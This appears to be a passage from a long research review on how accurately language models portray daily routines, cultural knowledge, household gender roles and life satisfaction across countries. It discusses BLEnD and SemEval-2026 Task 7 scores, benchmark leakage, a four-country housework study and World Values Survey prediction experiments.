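The United States is about the easiest country for a model to pass these tests on. English-language text about American life is abundant, the government publishes time-use figures every year, and models learn from research articles that discuss those figures. The strongest models in the Nigerian test gave American statistics far more accurately than Nigerian ones. If a model is off by three hours on an American's working day, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better for a country with less text, and if that country also has no diaries, nobody would notice the error.

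Comparisons from elsewhere mostly cover one city each. Bougie and Watanabe's *CitySim* (2025) simulates 1,000 residents of Tokyo for two months. The time these simulated residents spend on work, commuting, housework and personal care closely matches Japan's 2021 time-use survey in each age group. *CityReal* (2026) reports the same for 3,000 residents, but it first adjusts them towards population statistics, so part of the match is built in. *GTA* (2026) simulates Berlin with personas fitted to the census and a local travel survey, then checks their schedules and means of transport against real distributions.

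*When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (Santos, Viana and Silva, 2026) comes nearest to a test across countries. It compares two simulators with records of people's movements in Greater Paris and Shanghai. One simulator is the paper's own reconstruction of *CitySim*, whose code is not public. Both simulators reproduced some of the broad shares of activities, but not how far people travel, how long they stay in a place or what they do next. Some of these failures may come from the reconstruction, but a simulator can evidently get the hours per activity about right and still be wrong about where people go and how long they stay.

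Unlike time-use diaries, however, movement records don't cover what people do at home. No published study appears to have compared generated schedules with time-use diaries from several countries, though pooled collections hold diaries from dozens of countries that could be used for this. A researcher could give a model the same persona in Spain, Italy and Britain, ask for a working day in each, and see whether the dinner times differ by as much as they do in the diaries.

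## A test of everyday knowledge across some thirty cultures

Researchers have tested what models know about daily habits in many places, though with short questions instead of schedules. In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected answers to the same 500 questions in 16 countries and regions. The questions, such as what time people in a region usually have dinner, cover food, sport, family, education, work, and holidays and leisure. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended the collection to 33 combinations of language and culture and ran a competition on it, in which 62 teams submitted final entries.

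A model that does badly on such questions is unlikely to describe home life in those places well. A good score is weaker evidence that it can, because the answers are only a few words long and most of the questions have little to do with household routines. Only 63 of the 500 questions are about family and 68 about working life, while 105 are about food and 88 about sport.

### Five people for each culture

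At least two native speakers from each of the 16 places wrote 10 to 15 questions per topic. Myung and colleagues removed duplicates and questions that could apply to only one country. They turned the rest into templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", and filled in each country's name. Native speakers then translated the questions.

Five people from each place answered each question. They had to be native speakers who had spent more than half their lives there, although the researchers could not always meet this requirement for North Korea. In eight places the researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and in the other eight, including Ethiopia and Azerbaijan, they recruited people directly. Each person could give up to three short answers, or choose "I don't know" or "not applicable to our culture".

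For the 2026 extension, a lead researcher for each new language and culture recruited at least five local people, who first had to pass a 30-question test and could not use search engines or language models. Five people are far too few to represent a country, and neither team claims otherwise. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that some of their five came from the same locality.

Local reviewers then discarded answers that missed the point of the question and merged different wordings of the same answer. For example, they merged "apple" and "apples" but kept "fruit" and "mango" separate. This left a list of answers for each question, with the number of people who gave each one. In the original data, the most popular answer received an average of 3.16 votes out of five.

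In the test's short-answer format, the model writes its own answer, and a program marks it correct if it matches any answer on the list, even one that only one person gave. In the English-only multiple-choice format, the model picks from four options. The correct option is the most popular local answer, and the other three are answers from other countries.

### From Singapore to Morocco

Ousidhoum and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with an instruction to answer briefly. On the new short-answer questions, it got 59.5% right on average. Its best score was 85.2%, for Singapore in English, and its worst was 31.2%, for Morocco in Arabic. Thirteen of the new places have scores in both the local language and English.

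| Place | Local language | Score in local language | Score in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japanese | 66.4% | 54.0% |
| France | French | 78.6% | 67.4% |
| Saudi Arabia | Arabic | 61.4% | 54.4% |
| Egypt | Arabic | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Taiwan | Mandarin | 63.4% | 57.4% |
| Bulgaria | Bulgarian | 60.2% | 57.0% |
| Philippines | Tagalog | 64.4% | 61.2% |
| Sweden | Swedish | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Basque Country | Basque | 46.0% | 53.6% |
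| Ecuador | Spanish | 53.2% | 61.2% |
| Sri Lanka | Tamil | 38.6% | 47.4% |
| Morocco | Arabic | 31.2% | 43.4% |
| Ireland | Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% |

Compared with English, the local language raised scores in eight places and lowered them in five, and the two averages are almost the same, at 56.2% and 56.5%. But scores in the local languages span 47 points, compared with 24 in English, so much of the apparent gap between cultures is due to language. The original study found a similar pattern, with better results in Spanish and Chinese than in English and worse results in Amharic, Azerbaijani and Sundanese.

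One team, K-NLPers, had several models debate each answer and scored 54.8% in Irish and 54.4% in English, so the Irish questions themselves were not 19 points harder. The result for Ecuador is more surprising, because models usually handle Spanish well. The three highest-ranked teams all did better on Ecuador in Spanish than in English, so the problem was probably particular to GPT-4.1.

Morocco still has the lowest score in English, so language explains only part of the difference. The choice of model can also matter a great deal. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), human judges scored the knowledge of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash five times higher than that of the next best model.

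Some of the difference also comes from the marking. The program ignores accents and many word endings, but it still misses some correct wordings. When the team GUIR had people mark its Persian answers instead, its score rose by 18 percentage points. Questions also become easier when local people disagree, because the list of accepted answers is longer. It would be surprising if GPT-4.1 were really more accurate about daily life in Singapore than in the United States, where it scored 80.2% on the older questions. Longer lists might help explain its higher score for Singapore.

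Myung and colleagues examined wrong answers from GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, and classed 48% of those for Ethiopia as stereotypical. For West Java, the model frequently answered questions about food with "seblak", one of the region's most famous dishes, and for North Korea it often described South Korean habits. Errors like these would be hard to spot in a model's description of a household, because seblak for dinner in West Java looks like accurate local detail.

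GPT-4.1 did much better on multiple choice, averaging 92.7% on the new questions. For Bulgaria it scored 99.2%, compared with about 60% on short answers. A model that can't name what Bulgarians usually eat at some occasion may still find the right answer by ruling out the three that come from other countries. A request to invent a Bulgarian family gives the model no options to choose from, so the short-answer scores are the better guide to how it would do on that task.

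In *BLEnD-Vis*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reversed some of the multiple-choice questions, so that a model had to name the region where people eat a certain food or follow a certain custom. Average accuracy across twelve models fell only slightly, from 54.0% to 52.0%, and GPT-4o's fell from 69.6% to 63.4%. But the average rose from 64.9% to 77.4% for the United States and fell from 49.5% to 35.5% for North Korea. The models may have guessed a well-known country when they were unsure.

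No BLEnD scores appear to be available for the leading models of late 2026, which may well do better than GPT-4.1.

### Near-perfect scores on the older questions

The original questions and answers have been public since 2024, and some teams did suspiciously well on them. The team king001, which won the short-answer competition, got every question about China right in both Chinese and English. Its other scores on the older short-answer data range from 93.6% to 100%. Another team, qinchihongye, had nearly identical results.

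Jin, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *king001 at SemEval-2026 Task 7*, describe the winning system, which searches a collection of documents about each region and passes what it finds to GPT-5.2 to write the answer. They report an official total of 78.77, the plain average of 61 scores. The 30 scores on older data average 98.6%, and the 31 on new data average 59.5%. On the new questions, the system did no better on average than GPT-4.1 with a simple instruction.

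The older questions do not seem to be easier. GPT-4.1 averaged about 60% on them across the nine places with available scores, almost the same as on the new ones. Better knowledge probably does not explain king001's results either. King001 scored 97.8% on Ethiopia in both Amharic and English, while GPT-4.1 scored 35.4% and 42.2%. Because the marking program rejects many good answers over their wording, a system that gets 99.2% in Persian must be matching the exact words on the list.

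Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that the developers of GPT-5 and Gemini trained their models on the public data. The documents that king001's system searched could also have included the public answers, but Jin and colleagues' abstract describes the collection only as large, multilingual and specific to each region. The scores alone don't show which happened. In response, the organisers reported only the new data in the main part of their paper and moved the older results to an appendix.

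The multiple-choice results are less clear, because high scores are normal in that format. The winner, GUIR, scored 98.5% on the older questions and 94.8% on the new ones. GPT-4.1 rose from 87.9% to 92.7%, so GUIR's lead shrank from about 11 points to about 2. This could also be a sign of leakage, but GUIR's method, which has models vote and debate, may have helped more on the older questions.

Leakage has become a wider problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests four base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained further to be useful assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. If it then produced another question from the same test, word for word and with the correct answer, they counted that question as leaked.

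One model, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 85% of the questions in the science test OpenBookQA, while the other three reproduced none. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average score across 20 tests fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and the model dropped from first place to last. BLEnD was not one of the 20 tests, but anyone with access to a base model could check BLEnD the same way.

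The same problem could affect tests of generated households. A model trained on a country's published time-use tables may reproduce them well and still have no information about a country without any. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the published figures, but it makes the test overstate the model's accuracy for places where surveys are missing. The 2026 extension avoided this by collecting new answers in new places, and a household study could avoid it by using a survey published after the model was trained.

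### Thanksgiving in China

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, criticise writing a question for one country and translating it for others. One of their examples is a BLEnD question about the main dish at Thanksgiving in China, where people don't celebrate the holiday. They also object that questions about what people "usually" do have no single correct answer and tend to invite clichés.

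The organisers had partly dealt with the first problem. People could say that a question did not apply to their culture, and for the original multiple-choice test Myung and colleagues removed a question for every culture if it did not apply to one of them. This removes questions about Thanksgiving for the United States as well as for China, so the remaining questions favour habits that exist everywhere in some form.

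Ousidhoum and colleagues kept questions in the short-answer test even where they did not apply to a culture. Every short-answer score on the new data is a multiple of 0.2%, or one question in 500, which suggests that all 500 questions counted in every place. A culture's score could then be lower partly because more of the questions make no sense there. Scores for only the questions that apply would help.

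Translation is still a reasonable choice for comparing countries, since scores from different questions in each country would be hard to compare. Time-use surveys rely on common categories for the same reason. A question about when people have dinner works almost anywhere, unlike one about a particular holiday.

The criticism about clichés is harder to answer. The organisers told people to avoid stereotypical questions and accepted several answers to each question. But local people can repeat clichés about themselves, and a model that repeats the same cliché is marked correct.

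Branco and colleagues also argue that naming the country in the question makes the test too easy, because people who talk to a chatbot rarely mention where they live. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this, with gaps of more than 10% in most models between prompts with and without cultural context. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) therefore leaves country names out of the BLEnD questions. The problem matters little for generated households, because researchers who want a Swedish family will say so. *Localized Cultural Knowledge* also reports a more relevant result, a trade-off between how well answers fit the local culture and how varied they are.

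Branco and colleagues want to test what people regard as their own culture, which is different from what a survey measures. They say that Portuguese people mainly live in buildings of three to seven floors, but that this is not part of Portuguese culture because nobody there thinks of it that way. They may be right, but an energy planner would care much more about the buildings than the culture.

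### What a correct answer proves

In the town from earlier, 40% of households have dinner at seven and the rest eat at other times or not together. Suppose five people from randomly chosen households each report their own dinner time, and the test accepts any time that at least one of them gives. If a share s of households eat at a given time, the chance that the test accepts that time is 1 − (1 − s)⁵.

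| Model's answer | Share of households | Chance that the answer counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 40% | 92% |
| Eight | 25% | 76% |
| Six | 20% | 67% |

A model that answers "six" would be marked correct about two thirds of the time, although only one household in five eats then. A model that gives the most common time would be marked wrong by chance in 8% of such towns. If each person gives more than one answer, as BLEnD allows, even more answers count as correct.

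The multiple-choice format accepts only the most popular answer, but five people are too few to estimate how popular it is. If three of them give the same answer, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of households it describes runs from about 15% to 95%. That interval assumes a random sample, which BLEnD's respondents were not. They were also giving their impressions of what people in their region usually do, which can be as misleading as the belief that Spaniards keep late hours.

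So a model could get full marks on every question about dinner and still provide no estimate of how many households eat at eight. Its score would show that it knows at least one plausible answer, or the most common one among a handful of people. That may be enough for someone writing a language textbook or checking a story for obvious mistakes.

Some methods that raise the score would even make generated households worse. Pinetree, which came third in the multiple-choice competition, told its models to prefer widely practised habits and to favour the national norm where regions differ. This makes sense for a test that rewards the most popular answer, but the same instruction in a prompt for 100 Moroccan families would remove much of the variety that a planner needs.

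The test also provides little evidence about who does which task at home. The organisers told people to avoid stereotypical questions and gave "Who usually does the house chores in [region X]?" as an example. That question suits the format poorly because the likely answer in many places is "women", and a model could answer correctly without knowing whether men there do a tenth of the housework or nearly half. Surveys avoid the problem by asking people about the division of work in their own homes.

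## Who does the housework: model and human answers in four countries

In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who does each of 22 household tasks, on a scale from "almost always" men to "almost always" women. They asked eight language models the same questions, and separately had the models write scripts about someone doing each task. The models' direct answers mostly agreed with people's, but their scripts contained more men than those answers would suggest, especially in Hindi and Yoruba.

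### A survey through Facebook

Kazemi and colleagues recruited 695 adults through Facebook advertisements and paid them to answer a survey in an automated Messenger chat. Of these, 260 were in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and only 30 in the United States, where good official figures already exist. Respondents outside the United States could choose English or a local language (Hindi, Swahili, Hausa or Yoruba), and slightly more than half chose English. Only 47 people answered in Hausa, and 23% of them were women.

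An answer scores −2 if men "almost always" do the task, −1 if men "most often" do, 0 for "equally", and +1 or +2 for the matching answers about women. The researchers dropped "don't know" answers and averaged the rest for each task and country. If answers to a question have a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error from chance alone is about ±0.14 for the Indian average and ±0.36 for the American one.

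These margins would hold only for a random sample, but the respondents were recruited through Facebook advertisements. People who answer such advertisements are younger, more urban and more educated than their neighbours. Kazemi and colleagues argue that they are also the most likely to use language models, which makes them a reasonable audience for judging generated media. Their answers are less informative about homes without a smartphone.

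Twelve of the 22 tasks are occupations, such as engineer, hairdresser and farmer. The ten domestic tasks include shopping for groceries, playing with children, earning money and being the main authority in the home, but not cleaning, laundry or cooking at home. In the United States in 2025, women spent 2.38 hours a day on household activities, including 1.72 hours on housework and food preparation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*. The study therefore leaves out most of what a time-use diary would count as housework.

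For occupations, the 30 Americans' answers correlated with official employment figures at 0.95, which is reassuring for such a small sample. The Indian answers correlated at only 0.42. Their correlation was 0.89 for formal jobs such as doctor and secretary, but −0.01 for informal work such as farming. Kazemi and colleagues attribute this to labour surveys missing many women in informal work. That is plausible, though the mostly urban respondents could also be wrong about farmers. The researchers had no comparable figures for Kenya or Nigeria.

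The answers about domestic tasks had a correlation of 0.94 with household surveys and polls. But the comparison could cover only eight of the 40 combinations of task and country, and some of the benchmarks, such as Gallup's polling on household tasks, are also based on what people say about who does what.

### From answers to scripts

Five of the models were general-purpose: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, three Llama models from Meta, and Mistral Small. Developers had adapted the other three to Indian or African languages. For the direct question, each model stated in a sentence or two who typically does the task in a given country, and GPT-4o-mini turned the reply into a score. The general-purpose models' scores correlated with the survey at 0.81 on average, so these models had largely learned which tasks people associate with women and which with men.

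One prompt in the second test asked for a short video "featuring an American person working as a medical doctor". Others asked for long videos, podcasts, films or images. None of the prompts mentioned gender. GPT-4o-mini then identified the main character, scoring a woman as +2, a man as −2 and anything unclear as 0.

With model, task and country held constant, the scripts scored 0.72 lower than the direct answers (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10), which means they showed more men doing the housework. Kazemi and colleagues convert a score to a male share with the formula (2 − score) / 4, so the male share was 18 percentage points higher in the scripts. The correlation with the human survey was about 0.23 lower for the scripts than for the direct answers.

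The direction of this result is more certain than its size. When the researchers had other programs score the direct answers, the shift shrank to between 0.42 and 0.58. When they reduced the direct answers to the same three values as the scripts, the shift was 0.54, with an interval that only just excluded zero.

The conversion also assumes that "most often" women means 75% women. If a model used the phrase for a 60% majority and then wrote scripts with 60% women, its score would drop from +1 to +0.4 even though its answers were consistent. Scores for men's tasks would rise towards zero in the same way, so this effect can't easily explain an overall shift towards men, but it does affect results for single tasks.

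### More men in the supermarket

The published scores for the ten domestic tasks average all eight models.

| Domestic task | Shift | Direct answers | Generated media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing with children | −1.83 | +1.31 | −0.52 |
| Shopping for groceries | −1.58 | +1.57 | −0.01 |
| Educating and disciplining children | −1.48 | +1.41 | −0.06 |
| Hosting guests | −1.42 | +1.34 | −0.08 |
| Caring for the elderly | −1.31 | +1.58 | +0.28 |
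| Small daily purchases | −1.28 | +1.75 | +0.47 |
| Large purchases | +0.15 | −0.76 | −0.60 |
| Being the main authority | +0.21 | −1.02 | −0.81 |
| Earning money | +0.45 | −0.67 | −0.22 |
| Representing the household in the community | +0.69 | −0.86 | −0.17 |

The average shift is −0.74 for domestic tasks and −0.56 for occupations, but the domestic average combines shifts in opposite directions. The six tasks that the models assign to women when asked fall from an average of +1.49 to almost exactly zero. The four they assign to men rise from an average of −0.83 to −0.45, towards women.

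The scripts make home life look more equal than the models' own answers do. Kazemi and colleagues describe the shift as a male bias like that in film and television, where men outnumber women by about three to one. A male lead fits the stereotype for engineers but goes against it for grocery shopping, so a planner who took such scripts literally would underestimate how much of this work women do.

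The researchers say those tasks moved towards women because they were already so male that they could hardly become more so. That doesn't fit the table well, since "earning money" started at −0.67 and could have fallen to −2. It seems more likely that a model has a general tendency in how it chooses main characters, which the task only partly changes.

A score near zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean equal numbers of men and women or many scripts in which nobody has a clear gender. Two people read 160 of the responses, and both identified the main character as a man or a woman in only 71.

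The largest shift was for "cook", from +1.16 to −0.94. The direct question gave only the word, which could suggest a mother cooking at home, while the request for a script called it an occupation, which suggests a chef. The Yoruba translation also confused "cook" with "police officer". For both reasons, this result is probably weak evidence.

The study did not include cleaning, which might have had different results. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that image generators mostly showed women doing cleaning tasks, including some that couples commonly share, such as making the bed.

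### The language of the prompt

The researchers wrote English prompts for all four nationalities and local-language prompts for the matching country. The percentages are scores converted to male shares.

| Country and language | Direct answers | Generated media | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% | −1.36 |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% | −1.27 |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% | −0.64 |
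| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% | −0.44 |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% | −0.39 |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% | −0.37 |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% | −0.30 |
| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% | −0.23 |

The last four shifts are too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who tested the models on India only in English would therefore see no clear problem, even though the same request in Hindi produced men in almost every case.

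The male share in the English scripts is 51.3% for all four nationalities. The researchers may have pooled the scripts, or the models may have written nearly the same mix for every country. Either way, the figures don't show that naming India instead of the United States in an English prompt changed who appeared.

Some of the difference between languages may come from the prompts. The printed Hindi example uses a grammatically masculine word for "person" and a masculine verb form, which may have made the models more likely to write about men. The Hausa example asks for "some Nigerians" working as doctors, so a script that follows it has no single main character and scores 0. That alone could explain why Hausa showed no clear shift.

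In the direct questions, the researchers wrote only the name of the task in Hindi or Yoruba and kept the rest of the question and the answer options in English. The Hindi row therefore compares a mostly English question with an entirely Hindi request. A model asked entirely in Hindi might also have given more male answers, which would narrow the gap between its answers and its writing.

Yoruba and Swahili pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she", so grammar is a less likely cause in those languages. The shared pronoun also makes gender harder to identify. The two human readers worked from English translations, and a translator has to choose a pronoun.

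Other studies also find many men in stories in South Asian languages. In *Multilingual in Name Only?*, Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 write 93 Urdu stories set in Pakistan, and counted 3.7 male protagonists for every female one. They didn't generate English stories for comparison, so the language may not be the cause. The models also mixed up relatives for whom Urdu has separate words, which matters for describing households. In one story, a visit to the mother's family features a grandmother called by the word for a father's mother, so a reader using the story to work out who lives with whom would put her in the wrong home.

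The effect of language also depends on the model. Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated about 350,000 children's stories in eight languages for *BIASEDTALES-ML*. With a Qwen model, stories about boys differed from stories about girls in similar ways across most languages. With a Llama model, the differences in English had little in common with those in several other languages, and were sometimes the opposite.

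Some audits of English output have found that models portray women too often. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), for example, describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT's stories overrepresented women in some male-dominated fields, perhaps because its developers had tried to reduce bias. If so, that training may work less well in Hindi.

### Locally adapted models

As a group, the adapted models did not avoid the shift towards men. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model trained largely on machine-translated examples, shifted towards men by 0.75, about as much as the average model. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, shifted by 0.26, which could be due to chance. Judging by the number of answers, Sarvam-M appears to have answered the direct questions for all four countries but written scripts only in Hindi, so its result is hard to compare with the others.

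UlizaLlama3, a Kenyan model, was the only one to shift towards women, by 0.26. Its developers trained it on conversations with pregnant women and new mothers. When asked who makes large household purchases, it named men (−1.35), but its scripts leaned neither way (0.00). For earning money, its score went from −0.75 when asked to +0.28 in the scripts. Kazemi and colleagues take this as evidence that the content of the training data matters, as well as its language. One model can't prove that, but N-ATLaS is a useful comparison because the two models are versions of the same Llama model.

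A developer could use this finding to put more women in scripts, but that would not make the scripts accurate. Kenyan women who write to a maternal health service are not a representative sample of Kenya, and neither are film scripts.

### What instructions fixed and what they made worse

Kazemi and colleagues also tried adding one of three instructions to the request for a script: to represent the genders in a balanced way, not to default to a male protagonist, or to match the real demographics of people who do the task in that country.

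The request for balance and the warning about male protagonists both reduced the number of men so much that every model except UlizaLlama3 ended up with more women than the survey would imply. GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 without an instruction to −0.22 with the request for balance and −0.09 with the warning.

Adding the same number of women to every task would not change the correlation, so the fall means that the instructions changed which tasks had more women than others. When asked for balance, GPT-5.1 tended, if anything, to cast women in the jobs that people associate with men.

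The request for realism avoided this but didn't help, as the models' correlations with the survey changed by between −0.19 and +0.01. This is disappointing because people simulating households would most naturally use that instruction. A running count of who does which task, like the one GPT-4o needed in the 109-country study, might work better than a general request.

### Beliefs about housework and minutes of it

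The survey measures what people believe about their country. Respondents did not report who shops in their own home or for how long, and official diary figures show how much answers about a country as a whole can leave out.

| Country and activity | Women, minutes a day | Men, minutes a day | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2024: unpaid domestic work | 236 | 24 | 9% |
| Kenya, 2021: unpaid domestic and care work | 270 | 54 | 17% |
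| United States, 2025: household activities | 143 | 95 | 40% |

The Indian figures come from the Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *Time Use Survey* (2025), and the Kenyan ones from Kenya's State Department for Economic Planning (2023). The categories differ, and the Indian survey includes children aged six and over, so small differences between the rows mean little. The American category also includes gardening and car repairs, and the men's share is 32% for housework and food preparation alone.

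"Most often women" would be a fair answer in all three countries, but American men do roughly two fifths of the work and Indian men less than a tenth. On a given day, 27% of Indian males and 82% of females do some unpaid domestic work, while in the United States 75% of men and 87% of women do some household activity, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026).

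The split also varies between individual tasks. American women average 0.14 hours a day on grocery shopping and men 0.10, so men do about 42% of it. Women average 0.26 hours on laundry and men 0.07, so men do 21%. Women do most of both tasks, but a schedule that divided them in the same proportion would be wrong about at least one.

A script that differs from people's beliefs may be closer to what people do. The models' direct answers about grocery shopping convert to a male share of 11%, and their scripts to 50%. The 50% figure is closer to the diaries for the United States. But both percentages are averages across four countries, so American scripts alone may not be closer to the diaries, and 50% is probably much too high for India.

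### From scripts to schedules

This study included no generated household schedules, so applying its findings to invented routines is an inference. The finding that carries over most safely is that a model's correct answer to a question does not guarantee that what it writes will be correct. A researcher might ask a model who does the shopping in Kenya, get a sensible reply, and conclude that it can be trusted to invent 1,000 Kenyan families. The scripts suggest that the researcher would still have to count who does the shopping in those families.

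The shift towards men in the scripts may not carry over to schedules. In the scripts, the model starts with a task and chooses a person to do it. In a schedule, it usually starts with a wife and a husband and chooses tasks for each, which can give the opposite impression. Suppose a model writes 100 scripts, 80 about men and 20 about women, and 16 of the men and 10 of the women go shopping. Most of the shoppers are men, but a woman in these scripts is two and a half times as likely as a man to be shopping.

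When researchers state a person's sex, models do tend to follow the stereotype. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (Rinki, Raj and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this with a schedule. It used models to generate daily to-do lists in ten South Asian languages for people of a given sex, religion, marital status and number of children. It then scored each text by how prominently it used words from a list of 923 that research on the region links to social expectations.

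In Hindi, Urdu and four related languages, the to-do lists that mT0-xxl generated for women scored 0.307 and those for men scored 0.043. Typical words for women were "clean", "chore" and "housewife", while men's lists were weakly linked with "responsibility". Asking the model to remove bias hardly changed the lists in these languages. The word list comes from studies of patriarchy and the seclusion of women, so it may contain more words that fit women. The model is also several years old and much weaker than current ones.

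Newer models show similar tendencies in other tasks. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), models from four families advised female job seekers to prioritize parental leave and childcare support, and male job seekers to prioritize company shares and chances to relocate. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026), Claude rated an imagined job candidate's personality in Korean, given only the candidate's sex. The gap in emotionality between women and men was five times as large as in Koreans' descriptions of themselves.

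A model's account of an Indian family could therefore overstate or understate the husband's share of the housework. He might do half the shopping, as in the scripts, or his wife might do all the housework, as in the to-do lists. A researcher could test for both errors by having a model describe days in the lives of several hundred married couples, in both Hindi and English, and adding up the minutes each spouse spends cooking, cleaning and shopping. India's survey interviewed every household member aged six and over, so its records could supply the same totals for real couples.

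## Predicting survey answers in dozens of countries

The housework study covered only four countries. The World Values Survey allows much larger comparisons because its interviewers ask the same questions about well-being, trust, religion and morals in dozens of countries. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models the profiles of 64,000 of its respondents in 64 countries and asked how satisfied each person was with life. Such questions have little to do with household routines, but they provide the best evidence on whether a model's accuracy varies between countries, because no test of generated schedules covers nearly as many countries.

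### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

The researchers drew 1,000 people at random from each country's sample for 2017 to 2022. Each person's profile listed up to 46 of their other answers and traits, including age, country, income, health, religion and how much control they felt over life. Four models from 2024 or early 2025 (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3) each returned one number per person.

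The researchers compared the language models with an ordinary regression, which gives every trait a weight and adds up the results. They fitted it to 80% of the respondents and used it to predict the answers of the other 20%. The regression was off by an average of 1.37 points on the survey's ten-point scale. GPT-4o mini and Llama were off by 1.57 points, and Gemma, the worst of the four, by 1.80.

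The real answers have a standard deviation of 2.28, according to the study's preprint, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025). If they followed a bell curve, someone who ignored the profiles and guessed the overall average for everyone would be off by about 0.8 × 2.28 = 1.8 points. Compared with this rough baseline, the regression's error was a quarter smaller, GPT-4o mini's and Llama's were about a seventh smaller, and Gemma's was no smaller. Gemma's guesses averaged 6.0, while people's answers averaged 7.0.

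The prompt may explain some of Gemma's shortfall. It used a scale from 0 to 10, but the survey's scale starts at 1, so a 7 in the survey corresponds to about 6.7 on the prompt's scale. The other three models received the same prompt and averaged between 6.9 and 7.3, so the mismatch probably had little effect overall.

The regression also had a large advantage because it learned from the answers of about 51,000 people, while the language models received none. But unlike the regression, the language models can be used where nobody has run the survey, so the more important question is how their errors vary between countries.

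### Satisfied Mexicans and dissatisfied Ethiopians

After the researchers allowed for income, health and other traits, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, depending on the country. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, and people in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe were much less satisfied. The models predicted that most countries would be within half a point of the United States, and Llama's predictions were within 0.2. They showed no advantage, or a small disadvantage, for the three Latin American countries, and placed the three least satisfied countries only slightly below average.

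GPT-4o mini, Llama and Claude made their largest errors in Ethiopia. Gemma made its smallest errors in Iraq and its largest in Mexico, as one would expect from a model whose predictions are too low almost everywhere.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that models learn mostly from text about rich countries with many internet users. Errors were indeed larger in countries with lower incomes, fewer people online and more inequality. The second is that income makes a bigger difference to life satisfaction in poorer countries, but the models' predictions gave it nearly the same effect everywhere.

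A lack of training text is a plausible explanation, but part of the pattern may have a simpler cause. Every method in the study, including the regression, did worst on people who reported low satisfaction, and such people are more common in some poor countries. If the regression's errors are also larger in those countries, a lack of training text cannot be the whole explanation.

The second explanation is that models rely on how closely ideas are associated in writing. The models overrated the effects of education and of valuing democracy, which people often write about approvingly, and underrated those of income and a sense of freedom. To test this explanation, the researchers gave the models fabricated research papers claiming, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with life and people with a dinosaur companion are less so, then asked about things the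 papers did not mention, such as keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. The predictions of GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama shifted gradually as the descriptions moved from unicorns towards dinosaurs, while Claude's hardly changed.

So these models generalise by similarity. But a person who had read only those papers might also guess that a dragon is more like a dinosaur than a unicorn. The experiment doesn't show that generalising by similarity caused the errors about education.

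The researchers partly corrected Claude's predictions by adding one sentence to the prompt, which said that average life satisfaction is lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions. The predictions for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe fell below those for the United States and came closer to the survey results, though a gap remained. Predictions for Latin America also changed, although the added sentence did not mention that region. As in the 109-country study, the improvement came from a statistic in the prompt that someone had to collect first.

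### Naming a country or using its language

A researcher who wants a model to answer questions about values as a Turk or a Mexican would has to decide whether to write the prompt in that person's language, name the country, or do both. Bulté and Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, tried all three with ten models. They took 63 questions from the World Values Survey and a similar questionnaire, had native speakers correct the translations into ten languages besides English, and collected 332,640 answers.

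Naming the country and changing the language both changed the answers, but naming the country brought them closer to residents' answers. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in an English prompt. This is convenient for researchers who work in English, but it may not hold for longer texts, since stories about Indians in the housework study featured far more men in Hindi than in English.

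Whatever the prompt, the answers remained closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Models from different countries behaved similarly, giving fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. Japan's place among the four closest countries is surprising if the cause is a surplus of Western text. Part of the reason may be that a model that answers near the middle of the scale will look closest to countries whose averages are near the middle.

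Newer models show a similar tendency. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 to answer as a typical human, and its answers resembled those of people in Catholic Europe. Naming a country brought the answers closer to those of people there, but did not close the gap. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions. Mentioning a country often changed the answers substantially, but not always towards that country's real answers.

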